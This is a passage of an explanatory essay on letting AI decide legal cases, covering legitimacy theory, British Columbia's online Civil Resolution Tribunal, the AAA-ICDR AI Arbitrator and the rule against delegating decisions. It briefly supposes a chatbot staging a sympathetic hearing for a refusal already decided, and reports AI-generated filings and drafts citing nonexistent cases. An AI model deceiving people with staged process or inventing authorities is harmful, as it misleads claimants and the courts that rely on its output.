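# Letting AI decide cases: when its judgments are legitimate and how people can challenge them

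## What does it mean to let AI judge a case, and what could make its judgment legitimate?

Adjudication means deciding a particular person's case by applying rules to facts, with a binding result. Courts do this, and so do benefit tribunals, private arbitrators and the officials who rule on claims inside government agencies. Many of these bodies have handed parts of the work to software. Some programs apply fixed rules, and others calculate a risk score from past cases. The newest are language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can summarise a file and write a decision with reasons. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), US federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in their inventory for 2025 and classed several hundred of them as "high-impact". The total includes uses other than deciding cases.

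Delegation means handing some or all of a decision to someone or something other than the person the law or the parties named to make it. It comes in degrees, as a hypothetical case shows.

Joan Petrie packs boxes in a warehouse. She hurts her back, cuts her hours and claims a disability benefit for people whose injury keeps them below 16 hours of work a week. The agency refuses her claim because the payroll record shows 22 hours a week in March. The record is wrong because her employer entered some unused holiday pay as hours. Petrie worked 12 hours a week that month.

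In the lightest form of delegation, software organises the file. It gathers and summarises the medical report, the payroll data and Petrie's form, and an officer reads them and decides. Even then, the summary can influence the decision, for example by putting the payroll figure at the top and Petrie's letter on page nine. An agency can delegate more by having the software add a score, say an 85% probability that Petrie is over the limit, which the officer sees before deciding. It can also have a language model draft the refusal, including the reasons, for the officer to sign. In the fullest form of delegation, the program issues the refusal and nobody at the agency looks at it.

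Organising, scoring and drafting all count as decision support, in which software gives a score, summary or draft to a human who makes the decision. A decision is fully automated if it takes effect without a human having considered the individual case. By that definition, an officer who signs forty drafts an hour without opening the files is part of a fully automated system, even if the officer is officially the decision-maker. Having a human make the decision doesn't always make things simpler for the claimant. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that she then has to understand how the human used the machine's recommendation, since an officer can misuse a good score or make up for a bad one.

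### Judging and predicting

In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, the American legal theorist Lon Fuller (1978) defines adjudication by how the affected person takes part. An institution guarantees her the chance to present proofs and reasoned arguments, and the need for an impartial judge follows from that guarantee. Fuller thought it wrong to start instead with an impartial official before whom people appear, because impartiality isn't unique to adjudication. A judge at a livestock fair is also impartial, but can refuse to hear from a cow's owner and still do the job properly.

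The decision also carries a burden of rationality. If Petrie can only argue, and the result need not even pretend to be rational, then in Fuller's words "the whole proceeding becomes a farce". A judge who sleeps through counsel's argument wrongs someone, but a voter who sleeps through a candidate's broadcast does not, because elections carry no such burden. Petrie is also claiming a right. Claiming a right, unlike asking for charity, means asserting that there is a principle by which others can test the claim, and here the principle is the 16-hour rule.

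Prediction works differently. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) explain how it works in cases such as lending and the detection of cheating in exams. The decision-maker wants to know a fact about a person, *y*, that it cannot observe directly, but it has features *x* (age, salary, exam answers) that tend to go with that fact. It uses past data to estimate *p*(*x*), the probability that the fact holds for someone with those features, and acts when *p*(*x*) exceeds a threshold τ. Whoever sets τ accepts in advance that some decisions will be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore distinguish a "normatively correct" decision, which matches the fact about the person, from an "epistemically correct" one, which follows from the true probability and the threshold.

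In Petrie's case, such a system would lead to a refusal. The agency refuses any claimant whose probability of being over the limit exceeds 0.8, and her records give 0.85. If that estimate is sound, about 85 of every 100 claimants with records like hers are over the limit and 15 are not, and the agency refuses all 100. Each refusal applies the threshold correctly, but Petrie is one of the 15. Her payslip would distinguish her from those over the limit, but it doesn't affect her score because the designers never made payslips a feature.

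Courts also accept error, since civil judges commonly find facts on the balance of probabilities and must sometimes find them wrongly. Fuller's account adds that the person can bring evidence about herself that nobody anticipated, and that the decision has to deal with it. This requirement does not rule out machines, since a language model can process a payslip and write a paragraph about it. It is harder to establish whether the payslip affected the result, or whether the model wrote a fluent paragraph to accompany a refusal it would have given without the payslip.

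Fuller also thought some tasks, which he called polycentric (many-centred), were unsuited to adjudication. One of his examples was a will that left a collection of paintings to two museums "in equal shares". Whichever museum gets the Renoir may want the Cézanne less, so there is no single issue on which either side can bring proof. Ranking several thousand applicants for a few hundred public flats looks like a problem of that kind. So does setting the threshold that defeated Petrie's claim, though deciding her own entitlement does not. Moving the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 would change the outcome for many other claimants and affect wrongful payments, which she can hardly address while arguing about her own hours in March. Fuller held that almost every case has some polycentric element and that the question is one of degree, and scoring adds a good deal to that element.

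### Three meanings of "legitimate"

Somebody who calls the refusal illegitimate might mean that the decision-maker lacked legal authority to decide, which is the power conferred on it by a statute or, in arbitration, by the parties' agreement. They might instead be making a moral complaint about deserved legitimacy, the standing a decision-maker has because its authority, procedure and results justify obeying it. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) is concerned with this moral sense. It grounds the legitimacy of a judgment in fair process as well as good reasoning, and treats each side's chance to be heard and to contest the other's evidence as a cornerstone of a fair trial. A third sense, perceived legitimacy, is the extent to which people in fact accept a decision-maker's authority as rightful.

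Each of these can exist without the others. Suppose a statute plainly allows the agency to refuse claims by computer, but the program misreads holiday pay, the agency knows it, and claimants despise the whole arrangement. The agency has only legal authority. Or suppose two neighbours ask a retired surveyor to decide where their fence should run, on terms no court would enforce. She hears both of them, walks the line and explains her answer well, but the rest of the street dismisses her as a crank. Her decision deserves respect, though neither the law nor public opinion supports it. Finally, a debt collector's website with a crest, a case number and a polite chatbot might get thousands of people to obey it without any authority or fair procedure.

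That last example has some empirical support. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, cites survey research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, which found that legal form raised the perceived legitimacy of even contentious policies such as online censorship, without rights guarantees or independent courts. Signs of fair treatment raised it more. Abiri uses "legitimacy" only in the perceived sense, and sensibly warns that a system can perform well and still not be accepted. The Chinese result also supports the converse warning, that acceptance is poor evidence that a system deserves to be accepted.

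### Why losers accept decisions

Much of the research on perceived legitimacy concerns procedural justice, which is about how fairly an authority reaches a decision, not who wins. The psychologist Tom Tyler, the field's best-known figure, found that people who deal with courts and police care a great deal about how the authorities treat them, and that fair treatment makes even an unfavourable result easier to accept. In his account, people want a chance to tell their side before the decision (voice), consistent rules rather than personal opinion (neutrality), courtesy and regard for their rights (respect), and officials who listen and try to do right by them (trustworthy motives).

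Some of the evidence covers what people do as well as what they tell interviewers. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) describes a study of non-binding arbitration in US federal courts in nine states, where litigants could accept or reject the arbitrator's award. Acceptance was more strongly associated with their view of the procedure (a standardised coefficient of 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20).

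The association between perceived fairness and legitimacy is solid, but the causal claim is much weaker, at least in policing, where researchers have examined it closely. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* finds convincing evidence that people who see legal authorities as fair also see them as legitimate, but little evidence that deliberate efforts to make policing fairer will substantially improve cooperation with the police. *Procedural justice and legal compliance* is similarly cautious about effects on crime, and emphasises the value of fair treatment in its own right. People's views of a procedure also depend on when they are asked. In work that MacCoun reviews, people asked before the outcome preferred whichever procedure promised them the best result, while people asked afterwards judged by how the authority had treated them. An agency that asks people who have never had a claim refused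 may therefore learn little about what Petrie will mind.

*How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?* finds that procedural justice affects courts' legitimacy mainly through whether people think judges are trustworthy and care about them, and less through voice and neutrality. A program can provide voice and neutrality by offering Petrie a text box and applying one rule to everybody, but showing concern is harder. Only experiments can show whether people believe a machine cares about them.

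The most uncomfortable limit is that a staged procedure can make people feel fairly treated. MacCoun describes a settlement conference where the lawyers had agreed terms without their clients present. One lawyer warned that his client might refuse the terms because she wanted a hearing, so the judge put on a robe, brought her into an empty courtroom and let her speak from the witness stand. She then accepted the settlement. She had voice and respect, but by Fuller's test her case had not been adjudicated. A chatbot that patiently drew out Petrie's account, then sent a refusal the agency had decided on the night before, would do the same at almost no cost to the agency.

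### Answering for the decision, and fighting it

A pleasant manner is therefore no substitute for someone who must answer for the result. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament or an audit office, and it need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, usually leaves that to parliament, which can put pressure on the minister. Publishing the scoring program's code would provide transparency, but Bovens holds that transparency is not enough for accountability because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by any particular forum.

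A program cannot be fired or fined, so the actor held accountable has to be a person or an institution, and delegation makes it harder to say which. Caputo treats accountability as possible only if outsiders can follow the reasons for a decision and identify who is responsible for it. At Petrie's agency, the candidates include the officer who signed, the manager who chose 0.8 and the company that sold the software.

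Contestability is a person's practical ability to show that a decision is wrong and have it changed. Petrie has it only if she can find out that the agency relied on the March payroll figure and someone who can reverse the refusal will look at her payslip. Huang and Grote define the word more narrowly, as giving a person information they can use as grounds for demanding that the decision be revoked. They distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the result, and require only the first. A payslip marked "holiday pay" might meet both standards, while a letter from a colleague who remembers Petrie being off most of March might only get her a review.

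Recourse is getting a better result by changing one's own circumstances, without claiming that the decision was wrong. A letter telling Petrie that she would qualify if she kept below 16 hours next quarter offers recourse, but it is useless to her because she is already below 16 hours and would forfeit the months she is owed. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish recourse, which assumes the decision is valid, from contestability, which assumes it may be mistaken. Agencies have some reason to prefer offering recourse because, as Huang and Grote observe, an institution that helps people find its errors risks losing trust and even facing liability.

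In human review, a person with power to change a machine's output examines it, before or after it takes effect. This may happen without Petrie asking or knowing. In an appeal, Petrie herself asks a different decision-maker to reconsider the case. A tribunal on appeal could read the payslip, find that she worked 12 hours and award the benefit. In judicial review, a court checks that a decision was lawful and fairly made, usually without deciding the case afresh. A court might strike down the refusal because the agency gave her no chance to comment on the payroll record, and send the claim back to the same agency, which could refuse it again. Had the agency asked for her comments and then reasonably preferred the employer's figures, the court might well have let the mistaken refusal stand. Caputo notes that when American courts do review the substance of agency decisions, they often ask whether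 a decision was plausible rather than whether it was correct.

### The case for delegation

None of this shows that Petrie would do better with a human decision-maker. A correct decision that arrives two years late does some of the same harm as a wrong one, and hearings take officials' time and cost people lawyers' fees and a day's pay. Software can process each additional claim very cheaply. Caputo suggests that agencies could use AI to work through masses of claims while courts, Congress and the public use it to examine the results. Even the more guarded *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* accepts that AI could manage repetitive small claims in which both sides file their claims and objections on digital forms.

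Human judges also follow the law less closely than their reputation suggests. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) describes experiments by Spamann and Klöhn in which professional judges were more likely than law students to rule for a sympathetic defendant and less likely to follow the relevant precedent. In a later experiment by Klerman and Spamann, sympathy made no difference, but the judges again paid little attention to the law. These experiments did not study real cases, and their results conflict on sympathy. Still, if sympathy can affect a result, two claimants with identical facts can get different answers, and a program that applies one rule to both could treat them more consistently. Its mistakes will be consistent too, so if it wrongly rejects claims where the employer records holiday pay as hours, every claimant in that position will lose.

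Human decision-makers don't always give reasons either. According to *But Is It Reasoned?*, American arbitrators traditionally didn't have to give reasons unless the parties asked for them. Most arbitration rules now require a reasoned award, but the paper says some arbitrators still explain too little and reviewing courts too often accept their awards anyway.

The strongest argument concerns people who get no hearing at all. In the 1980s New Jersey began sending car-accident claims worth up to $15,000 to short, informal arbitration hearings, hoping to relieve its trial courts. Few such cases had ever reached trial. MacCoun reports that 92% ended in private settlements before the program and 45% after it began. Litigants rated telling their side of the story above winning or saving money. The eligible cases also took longer to finish, the opposite of what officials had intended. A cheap AI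 tribunal could reveal the same unmet demand for hearings. The software could easily handle the extra cases, but the people who hear reviews and appeals would need time for them.

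## What have online tribunals and AI-assisted arbitration shown so far?

British Columbia has also found demand for cheap online hearings, which its Civil Resolution Tribunal has offered since July 2016. The tribunal is Canada's first public tribunal built around online dispute resolution, which means settling or deciding disputes mainly through a website, with or without AI. The tribunal's *About the CRT* reports that it had received 59,740 applications and closed 50,332 disputes by the end of March 2026.

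The tribunal's best-known software contains no AI, and a person decides every contested case. The tribunal is therefore a good test of moving hearings online, but it provides little evidence about letting AI decide cases. The American Arbitration Association has gone further. Since November 2025, it has offered an AI Arbitrator that drafts awards for a human to sign, though it may not have drafted any yet.

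### From questionnaire to ruling

A claimant in British Columbia starts with the Solution Explorer, a free and anonymous questionnaire. In a trial run described by the Legal Education Foundation, the user played a seller whose customer hadn't paid. The user answered questions about whether they were buying or selling, what had gone wrong and whether the buyer had started bankruptcy proceedings. Between questions the program provided short sheets of legal information, and near the end it produced a letter demanding payment.

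The program is a decision tree. Its designers wrote the questions and decided in advance where each answer leads, so two users who give the same answers get the same advice. The questions can still be confusing. The tester thought a seller might think the bankruptcy question was about the seller's own bankruptcy, and a government lawyer who had worked on the tribunal from the start agreed that the wording could be clearer. But a confusing question in a decision tree is easy to find and rewrite.

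Anyone who wants to go further files an application and usually pays a fee. Under the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Standard Rules* (2026), a respondent in the province has 14 days to answer. A respondent who does not answer is in default, and a tribunal member may assume liability and decide the case without them. If the respondent answers, the two sides can negotiate through a private online portal.

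When negotiation fails, the case moves to the facilitation stage, where a case manager tries to broker a settlement. The case manager can speak to each side separately, vet the messages between them and tell either side to hand over evidence. The parties generally may not disclose their settlement talks to the member who later decides the case. If they reach an agreement, a member can turn it into an order that a court will enforce.

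Disputes that don't settle go to a tribunal member, whom the provincial government appoints for a renewable term of up to five years. Each side uploads its evidence and up to 20,000 characters of argument per claim, and the applicant gets another 10,000 to reply. The member normally decides from these submissions but can order a video hearing. The losing side can ask the Supreme Court of British Columbia for judicial review. At least in principle, this procedure meets Fuller's test for adjudication.

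### Settled, defaulted or still waiting

People used the Solution Explorer, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's anonymous questionnaire, 35,146 times in the year to March 2025, and about a quarter of those sessions led to a claim, according to the tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report*. The tribunal takes this as a sign that many people solved their problems themselves. Some probably did, but because the questionnaire is anonymous, the tribunal can't tell how many simply gave up.

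The settlement figures have a similar weakness. Of the 6,928 disputes that the Civil Resolution Tribunal closed that year, it classed 54% as withdrawn or resolved by consent. Members made final decisions in 23%, and another 16% ended in a decision after someone failed to respond or to follow the rules. In one month in mid-2026, the tribunal recorded 378 withdrawals and only 48 resolutions by agreement. The tribunal points out that many people withdraw because they have settled privately. Others may have given up, and nobody has published a count of each.

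In 2024/25, the tribunal issued 1,044 default and non-compliance decisions in small claims, nearly as many as its 1,081 final decisions. A party who loses this way can ask the tribunal to cancel the decision. The tribunal ruled on 83 such requests that year and granted 73, generally because the respondent had never received the notice. So the safeguard works well for those who use it, but few people do, and they can only use it once they find out about the decision.

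Delay is the most obvious failure. The Civil Resolution Tribunal reported these figures for three successive years:

| Year to March | New applications | Disputes closed | Average days to close | Said they were treated fairly | Said the handling was timely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7,260 | 4,755 | 150 | 84% | 67% |
| 2024 | 7,815 | 6,126 | 208 | 83% | 60% |
| 2025 | 8,806 | 6,928 | 277 | 80% | 51% |

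The tribunal had 8,044 open disputes in March 2025 and 9,874 by mid-2026. Its chair, Shelley Lopez, writes in a post to users, *CRT Wait Times and What You Can Do*, that a typical small claim that goes to a final decision takes about two years. That includes about six months waiting for a tribunal member after both sides have finished their arguments. She blames a 66% rise in new claims since 2022 and funding that hasn't kept up.

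The tribunal can take applications online at any hour, but it still needs people to handle them. In March 2025 it had 25 facilitators and 18 full-time members, including the chair. Each closed dispute cost it an average of C$2,109, which is a lot for a body whose ordinary small claims limit is C$5,000, and fees covered about 4% of its spending. The longest queue is for the people who write decisions, so software that drafted them would be tempting.

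Participants seem to like the service apart from the wait. In the 2024/25 survey, 93% called the staff professional. However, only 487 of the roughly 11,000 people invited completed it (4%), and 71% of respondents were applicants, who had chosen to bring a case. The tribunal invited people whose disputes had ended earlier or by default and people still preparing for a ruling, but nobody who had already received a final decision in a contested case. MacCoun's review found that people judge a procedure differently before and after they know the result, so we can't tell from the 80% who felt fairly treated whether losers accept what a member decides. The monthly samples are tiny. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Participant Survey* (2026) for August had 28 responses, and one of the suggestions was "More person to person contact."

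### Beyond barbecues and bicycles

The tribunal began with condominium disputes and took on small claims in 2017. In 2019 it started deciding some car accident injury claims, with damages of up to $50,000. Since 2024 it has also handled complaints about intimate images shared without consent, and in March 2026 the maximum damages for these rose from $5,000 to $75,000.

Michael Mulligan, a barrister in British Columbia, thinks the tribunal's process suits a $300 dispute over a bicycle but not much of what the government has since added to its jurisdiction. In *Secret Decisions and AI Submissions*, he mainly objects to the tribunal's secrecy and lack of independence. Its members decide disputes with the Insurance Corporation of British Columbia, the government's car insurer, while depending on that government for reappointment. The tribunal also doesn't publish most of its intimate-image decisions.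 In one that it did publish, it imposed a $100,000 penalty on the social media company X, but Mulligan expects the penalty to be unenforceable in Texas. The applicant in that case had repeatedly filed AI-generated arguments citing decisions that didn't exist.

Some of these objections are stronger than others. A provincial judge might have had the same trouble collecting money from Texas, and privacy is a decent reason not to publish details about intimate images, though Mulligan replies that using initials would be enough. The tribunal's rules now forbid invented cases and fabricated evidence, including any created by AI tools. The objection about reappointment is harder to answer, because the problem remains even if a member reasons carefully.

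There is also evidence that procedures for small disputes fit larger ones badly. In 2020 the province's Court of Appeal quashed the tribunal's refusal to let a condominium corporation have a lawyer in a $26,000 claim. Macnab (2020) reported in *B.C. Court of Appeal quashes tribunal decision* that the tribunal had played down the claim's seriousness. Keeping lawyers out saves money and stops the richer side from gaining an advantage by hiring one, but the case for it weakens as claims get larger.

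The expansion has survived its main constitutional challenge. A judge struck down the tribunal's powers over car injuries in March 2021, and the Court of Appeal restored them the next year. Chief Justice Bauman called the scheme "an experiment with a new form of access to justice" (quoted in Castanet Kamloops, *Moving some ICBC matters to tribunal acceptable top court rules*). The Supreme Court of Canada then declined to hear the trial lawyers' appeal (Schmitz, 2022, *SCC rejects trial lawyers’ bid to appeal failed Charter challenge*), which settled the tribunal's legal authority but not the question of how well it uses that authority.

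### What happened when judges looked

In 2024/25, members of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal made 1,598 final decisions, and parties filed 33 applications for judicial review. The low number of applications is weak evidence that the decisions were accurate. Few people will go to a higher court over a $3,000 repair bill, and the court can overturn a decision on the merits only if it was patently unreasonable. The Supreme Court of British Columbia's *Sidhu v. British Columbia (Civil Resolution Tribunal)* (2025) describes this as the most deferential standard of review, under which a court may think the reasoning flawed and still let the decision stand.

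Cheryl Stein's case shows how far a written process can go in deciding whom to believe. A lift rod in the soft top of her Volkswagen Beetle broke while a garage was repairing a window. When she brought the car back, she asked the staff to stay out of it because of COVID-19 and lowered the top herself, which damaged it. Stein claimed $2,999 and said an employee called Justin had told her to lower the top. The garage said he had told her not to, but it filed a statement from its manager and nothing directly from Justin.

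In *Stein v. PS Motors Ltd* (2025), three judges of the Court of Appeal for British Columbia upheld the dismissal of Stein's claim, which a tribunal member had decided on the documents. The member thought it unlikely that Justin would tell a customer to lower a top with a missing rod, and Stein didn't dispute that the garage had told her the day before to leave it alone. The judges held that the member could use common sense to assess credibility and that the written hearing was fair. Stein hadn't asked for an in-person hearing or identified any evidence that she couldn't put in writing.

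This supports deciding small disputes on paper, but it gives much less support to letting machines decide them. The member had asked which story was more consistent with "common human experience", and the judges accepted that approach from a human adjudicator. Nobody asked them whether a language model's estimate of what a mechanic would say deserves the same deference.

Another judge had been stricter in 2024. The tribunal had ordered a condominium owner to undo some alterations that the owner said the president of the building's council had approved. The court set the order aside because the tribunal member had given too little thought to whether the disagreement about approval needed a fuller procedure. The judge held that when people represent themselves, a tribunal may have to hold an oral hearing even if nobody requests one. That duty remains after *Stein*, but merely claiming that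 the member could have judged honesty better in person won't be enough.

The harshest of these judgments concerned a 2017 car accident. The insurer, ICBC, held a driver named Devendra entirely at fault, and he asked the tribunal to reverse that finding and award him $3,000. The other driver had meanwhile sued him in the Supreme Court. The tribunal refused to decide his claim because it expected the Supreme Court to settle who was at fault. Carolino (2021) recounted in *B.C. Civil Resolution Tribunal’s decision in car accident case* that ICBC had already told the tribunal the lawsuit would not change ICBC's finding. Justice Murray found that the tribunal had acted "on the basis of predominantly irrelevant and/or non-existent facts" and sent the claim back for a proper decision.

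The mistake was narrower than that damning phrase suggests. The tribunal misunderstood how the other lawsuit worked and then left Devendra with nowhere to argue his case, but it didn't invent anything about the crash. BC Injury Law's *CRT Blasted For Arbitrary Decision Based on "Non-Existent" Facts* explains that the claim came in under the tribunal's ordinary small-claims powers, so the case isn't good evidence against its later accident powers. A human made this error with the correcting document already in the file, so neither an online format nor a human decider guarantees that what the parties send will be read and understood.

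In *Sidhu*, the tribunal's software contributed to a claim being dismissed as late. Iqbal Singh Sidhu applied on April 9, 2023, three days before the time limit on his car-injury claim ran out. On April 12, staff asked him for the $150 fee, and the software automatically set the payment deadline 21 days later, on May 3. Sidhu paid on April 13. The tribunal dismissed his damages claim as one day late because it read the statute as requiring both the form and the fee within the time limit.

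The judge found that reading tenable and did not find the procedure unfair on the record before the tribunal, but he sent the case back so that Sidhu could argue that the tribunal had discretion to hear him anyway. No AI was involved. A routine date calculation with no link to the legal deadline put an injured man's claim at risk, and he had to go to court to get another chance.

### Platforms that can and can't make people turn up

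Online marketplaces handle far more disputes than any tribunal. On eBay, a buyer can report that an item never arrived or didn't match its description. The seller gets a few days to respond, and if the two can't agree, either can ask eBay to decide. Colin Rule, who used to run the company's dispute system, has put its volume at about 60 million disputes a year, with software resolving some 90% of them without staff. Many of those resolutions were agreements between buyer and seller rather than machine judgments. The system has advantages that a benefits agency lacks. Both sides accept its terms when they join, eBay can answer many of the questions with a tracking number, and it can recover a refund from the seller without going to court.

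The European Union's Online Dispute Resolution platform, launched in 2016, had much less power than British Columbia's tribunal. It passed consumers' complaints to traders and, if both sides agreed, on to an approved dispute body, but it decided nothing. Most traders could ignore a complaint without penalty, and many did. Respondents take part in British Columbia's tribunal because they can lose the case if they don't reply. The EU closed its platform on July 20, 2025, under Regulation 2024/3228, because so few people benefited from it. Only about 200 cases a year across the EU reached a dispute body.

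### How the AI Arbitrator works

The AI Arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association and its international arm, the International Centre for Dispute Resolution (AAA-ICDR), can be used only if both sides agree. AAA-ICDR, a private body that administers arbitrations, launched it in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, describes it as the first AI tool that a major arbitral institution has used to generate awards, the binding decisions that end an arbitration. Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* reports that the association developed it using arbitrators' reasoning from more than 1,500 of its construction cases.

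The process in AAA-ICDR's *AI Arbitrator* requires both parties' consent. If either refuses, the case goes to ordinary arbitration. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities, the AI summarises them, and each party can confirm or correct the summaries. The AI then produces an account of the whole case, with a timeline, the parties' positions and the key issues. The parties can comment on this account, and their comments go to the human arbitrator.

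After that, the AI summarises the key issues for the arbitrator, who can edit them. It then analyses each issue, with feedback from the arbitrator, and drafts a proposed award. The arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it as needed and issues it. The parties see only the finished award, not the AI's summary, analysis or draft.

Letting the parties correct the AI's summary at the start is a safeguard against factual errors. If the AI reads an invoice for $48,000 as $84,000, the contractor who sent it will probably notice. But the reasoning can be bad even when the summary is accurate. Joan Petrie could make sure the summary mentioned her payslip if her benefit claim went through the same steps. If the draft then gave more weight to her employer's record for a bad reason, she would find out only if the arbitrator left that reason in the award.

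The association says that AI never replaces human judgment in this process and that the tool mainly helps with analysis and summary, though it also writes a proposed award. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) instead describes a tool that generates an outcome, which a human then reviews for reasoning and accuracy. Both accounts fit the published steps. Which is more accurate depends on whether the arbitrator works through the case file or just signs the proposed award.

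### Savings without a list of cases

The association advertises cost savings of 35–45% and cases that finish 20–25% faster, but elsewhere on the same page it calls the figures "early results" and gives the cost saving as 35% or more. Faegre Drinker attributes the figures to early testing, while the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) reported "projected" savings of 20–35% in time and 30–50% in cost.

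The projected savings are still estimates. Quinn Emanuel reported that the AI Arbitrator had not issued its first award as of March 2026, so savings figures circulating by then cannot have come from completed cases. They might come from simulations or from rerunning old disputes. Both would be sensible ways to develop the tool, but they would miss problems that arise in live cases, such as a contractor uploading the wrong contract or an arbitrator disagreeing with the draft and rewriting most of it. The association's page doesn't give the number of awards, the average length of a case or a comparison with similar disputes that humans handled alone.

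Slow uptake isn't surprising, because both parties must agree to use the AI Arbitrator. A contractor waiting for payment may want a quick award, but the company that owes the money often doesn't. Lawyers may also hesitate to be the first to tell a client that a machine drafted the decision against them. Firms could agree to the process when they sign a building contract, before either knows who will later want a delay. The European platform had a similar problem with voluntary participation, but there the trader could refuse to deal with the complaint at all, while a party that refuses the AI Arbitrator still faces a human one.

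Quinn Emanuel expected the service to expand to other kinds of dispute later in 2026, but the association's page still describes savings only for two-party, documents-only construction cases. The association also has a new product, the Resolution Simulator, which uses the AI Arbitrator to give lawyers a non-binding forecast of how an arbitrator might analyse their case before they file it. This could save some people from pointless claims. But a well-funded party could also test several versions of its argument on the same technology that might later draft the award, gaining a new kind of advantage over an opponent who didn't pay to do the same.

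### How little this says about full automation

The tribunal and the AI Arbitrator both work under favourable conditions. The tribunal gets its power from a statute, and the AI Arbitrator gets its power from the parties' agreement. Most of the tribunal's claims are for small sums. Construction disputes can involve a lot of money, but the AI Arbitrator handles only those that need no live witnesses. Both rely on written records, and in both a human who could have decided differently is accountable for the result.

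Few of those conditions hold for Petrie. She never agreed to let software judge her claim, and she may need the benefit to pay her rent. Some of her best evidence may come from a colleague who would talk to an officer but won't write a letter. It is much easier to serve a contractor with a lawyer and a folder of invoices through a website.

The good reviews in British Columbia can't be credited to automation either. Participants praised the website's convenience, but they also praised the case managers, and the long waits come largely from a staff shortage. Replacing staff with automation might shorten the waits but lose part of what users liked. The survey can't show which effect would be larger, because no group of users went through the process without case managers.

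The most useful missing figure for the AI Arbitrator is how often arbitrators change its drafts, though it would be hard to interpret alone. If they changed one award in twenty, the drafts might be excellent, or the arbitrators might be accepting them without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. A better test would give the same files to a second group of arbitrators who never saw a draft, then have experts compare the awards without knowing which ones began as AI drafts. The test would be fair only with cases the association had not used to build the tool. British Columbia's published decisions would be easier to get, but they give only the member's account of the evidence, and in a case like Devendra's the error was in that account.

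## May a judge or an arbitrator hand the decision to AI?

An arbitrator who signs an AI draft without checking it may get the case wrong, and a court may also annul the award. Courts have long held that a person given the power to decide may not pass it to someone else, and they can cancel a decision that breaks this rule even if the result was defensible. In April 2026 a Quebec judge annulled an award on this ground because the arbitrator had relied on legal authorities that didn't exist. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* calls it the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

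### The clerk's draft and the model's draft

Lawyers call the rule *delegatus non potest delegare* ("a delegate may not delegate"). In the Supreme Court of Canada's version, a body that receives a power from a statute must exercise that power itself unless the statute expressly or impliedly allows it to delegate. A legislature can therefore pass a law that lets software decide parking appeals, and this rule won't prevent it. In arbitration, the parties' agreement plays much the same role as the statute.

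A companion rule is that "the one who decides must hear". The US Supreme Court stated it in *Morgan v. United States* (1936), after livestock agents at the Kansas City stockyards complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had fixed their maximum fees without reading the evidence or the briefs. The Court held that the agents were entitled to a trial of that complaint. An examiner could take the evidence and subordinates could sift it, as long as the Secretary considered it before deciding.

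The rule proved hard to enforce. The agents' lawyers questioned the Secretary about how much of the record he had studied. When the dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the Court disapproved of this questioning, because judges don't have to submit to it and the Court thought officials in a similar role shouldn't either. As a result, someone who suspects that an official signed a draft without reading it usually can't question the official about it.

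Judges have relied on clerks' drafts for generations. Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge quoted in the ABA Journal, thinks trial judges can't write a first draft on every issue, but holds the judge responsible for the final opinion. A judge can use a clerk's draft and still follow the first rule if the judge tests the reasoning and is willing to reject it. To follow the second, the judge must also know the evidence and arguments well enough to notice what the clerk left out.

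The same tests apply to a model's draft. Suppose the officer handling Joan Petrie's benefit claim receives an AI draft that refuses it based on the employer's payroll record. If the officer opens the file, reads Petrie's payslip and still prefers the payroll record, the officer has decided the case, even if the model wrote every word of the refusal. If the officer reads only the draft, and the draft omits the payslip, nobody with the power to decide has heard her side.

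In practice, a clerk's draft differs from a model's. A judge chooses the clerk, can ask why she discounted a witness and can fire her for inventing a case. A clerk also needs days to write a long opinion, which limits how many drafts reach the judge. A model can produce hundreds in that time, more than the judge can read carefully.

In 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, acknowledged that AI use by an intern and a law clerk had led to error-filled rulings, which the judges had withdrawn. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes a letter calling one of the rulings "a draft that should have never been docketed". It also reports that interim guidance for the federal courts cautions against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases, to AI.

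### Five authorities nobody could find

The Quebec dispute was about money for empty beds. Centre de Santé Osman, which houses adults in need of care, had agreed to take residents from a Montreal health authority. Osman claimed about C$1,225,000 for 23 months when it said beds were ready and the authority paid nothing. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. The agreement allowed 90 days to file a written notice of disagreement. Osman's trade association, ARIHQ, filed one in August 2024, which the authority said was two and a half years late.

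Under the agreement, the parties had to choose one arbitrator from a list of ten to decide such disputes. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, heard both sides for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later because it was late. ARIHQ and Osman then asked the court to annul his award.

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court explained that a Quebec court can't annul an arbitration award for being wrong or even unreasonable. Justice Martin Sheehan therefore rejected the first argument for annulment, that the 90-day limit unlawfully shortened the three years the Civil Code allows for a contract claim. Even if the arbitrator had misread the Code, that would not have been a ground for annulment, and the result didn't offend public policy.

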